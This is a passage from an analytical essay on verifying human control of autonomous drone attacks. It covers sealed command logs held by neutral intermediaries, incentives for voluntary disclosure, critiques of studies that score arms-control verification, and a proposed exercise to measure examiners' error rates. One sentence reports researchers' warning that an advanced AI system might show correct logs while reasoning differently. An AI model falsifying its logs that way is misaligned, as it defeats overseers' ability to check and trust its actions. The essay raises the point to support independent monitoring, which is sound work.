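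Altmann's voluntary version, with hashes held by a trusted intermediary, needs no agreement about the law. It could appeal to a state that expects false accusations. If the operators of the Kargu-2 drones in Libya had sealed their command logs in 2020, and humans had controlled all the attacks, the operators could have answered the UN panel with evidence instead of a denial. The ICRC may not want to be the intermediary, because it is able to visit prisoners partly because governments trust it not to testify against them. A neutral state or a group of universities could hold the hashes instead.

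Under a voluntary system, a state could seal records of only the attacks that reflect well on it. Economists describe a process called unravelling that could counter this. If proof is easy to provide and everyone knows that a state could provide it, the best-behaved states disclose first. Observers then think worse of those that remain silent, so the next best have a reason to disclose too, and this continues until observers treat silence as a sign of guilt. The argument fails when states have innocent reasons to withhold proof, such as protecting military secrets. Sealed records reduce the risk to those secrets, so they might move some states towards disclosure, though probably not all.

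These positions are easier to combine than the public debate suggests. Blanchard and Goussac concluded from confidential interviews with diplomats that states weigh many options, which the debate reduces to a choice between a binding treaty and no treaty. Marijan would likewise combine binding commitments, voluntary measures and exchanges of information. Voluntary sealing looks like the best place to begin because it would cost little and show whether stricter arrangements could work, although it would not constrain a state determined to cheat.

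### How often have states agreed to outside checks?

Two short analyses from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 give some idea of what states have accepted. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight.

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body has access and can check what states say |
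| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but no procedure binds them |
| None | The agreement has no oversight |

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight. The researchers counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. On these figures, a drone treaty with its own examiners would go against the trend of the past quarter-century.

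The figures are rough. The event lasted two days, and the researchers describe the four levels without giving detailed rules for sorting agreements into them. Their definition of verification requires an independent body, yet they count New START and the INF Treaty, whose parties inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which relied on each side's own satellites. The zero for the 2000s is also doubtful, because in 2006 five Central Asian states created a nuclear-weapon-free zone and agreed to IAEA inspections, which seems to meet the definition. Because every agreement counts once, a nineteenth-century pact between two countries has the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

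In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from the same database on a scale of 0 to 100. The score combines six features: the number of checking methods, how deep the access goes, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections happen automatically, whether the treaty provides for satellites and similar national means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. START I scored 58.69 and New START 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions. The researchers concluded that treaties with many members produce weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

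That conclusion partly reflects their choice of weights. They weighted the number of methods and the depth of access at 2.0 each, automatic inspections and coverage at 1.5 each, and independence and national means lower. The low weight for independence favours pairs of rivals who inspect each other over treaties with an international inspectorate. Readers can change the weights in an online tool, which helps, but the decimals suggest more precision than the method can support.

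The scores also reflect what a treaty permits, which may differ from what its parties do. New START, one of the highest-scoring agreements, had no inspections for almost six years before it expired in February 2026 with no successor. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

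Its end weakens the case for copying mutual inspection. One side could stop the whole system, and did so while at war with a country that the other side was arming. An organisation with many members would not collapse just because A withdrew, and it would keep the hashes that A had already deposited. But A could still refuse to open the records they were computed from.

### What scientists could test first

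States can find out whether sealed records work without a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could share earthquake measurements to detect underground nuclear tests. The group, which included scientists from both sides of the Cold War, kept working even though there were no multilateral negotiations on a complete test ban for most of the next two decades. It ran trial exchanges of data in 1984 and 1991 and began a much larger one in January 1995.

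Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and could base much of its monitoring system on methods that had already been tried. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

Seismologists had some advantages that drone researchers would lack. They could practice constantly on earthquakes, and they did not need a country's permission to record its explosions, because the waves cross borders. Evidence about who ordered an attack stays inside A's equipment, so armies would have to supply both the attacks and the data, which they could do through military exercises.

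Two friendly armies could test the system by staging 400 simulated attacks with glass boxes fitted. The organisers would secretly let software choose the target in 40 of them, and would also jam some radio links and destroy a few archives. Examiners would then try to pick out the 40 from the sealed records. If they wrongly condemn none of the 360 lawful attacks, the organisers can be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below about 0.8 per cent, far below the 5 per cent at which most accusations against a law-abiding army would be wrong. If the examiners also find all 40 violations, the rate of missed violations is probably below about 7 per cent. These rates would apply only to conditions like those in the exercise, so it should include another team that is free to forge records and tamper with the boxes.

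Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, call on AI researchers to take a leading role in this work. They want verification to involve several countries, because under current AI commitments each party mostly checks itself. States would first have to agree which code, training data, model weights and logs they could share without giving away secrets. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, as a model for building contacts before governments are ready to negotiate.

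Their priorities would need some adjustment for drones. They propose research into whether limits on computing power could reduce military risks, but a small drone needs very little computing power to attack autonomously. They also warn that an advanced AI system might display correct logs while reasoning differently, which is a good reason to keep the glass box separate from the software it checks. Hardware engineers and drone operators would be at least as important to such a project as AI researchers.

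The test-ban scientists also had government appointments and government data, which an academic conference can't provide. The seven countries that pressed hardest for a protocol in November, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, could sponsor a similar group for drones. Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate outside the convention, as they did over cluster munitions in 2007, and that they set a deadline and decide by vote so that no country has a veto. The resulting treaty would probably leave out the largest military powers at first. Its members could still fit glass boxes to their own drones and publish the error rates, which would give the next negotiators measurements to discuss.
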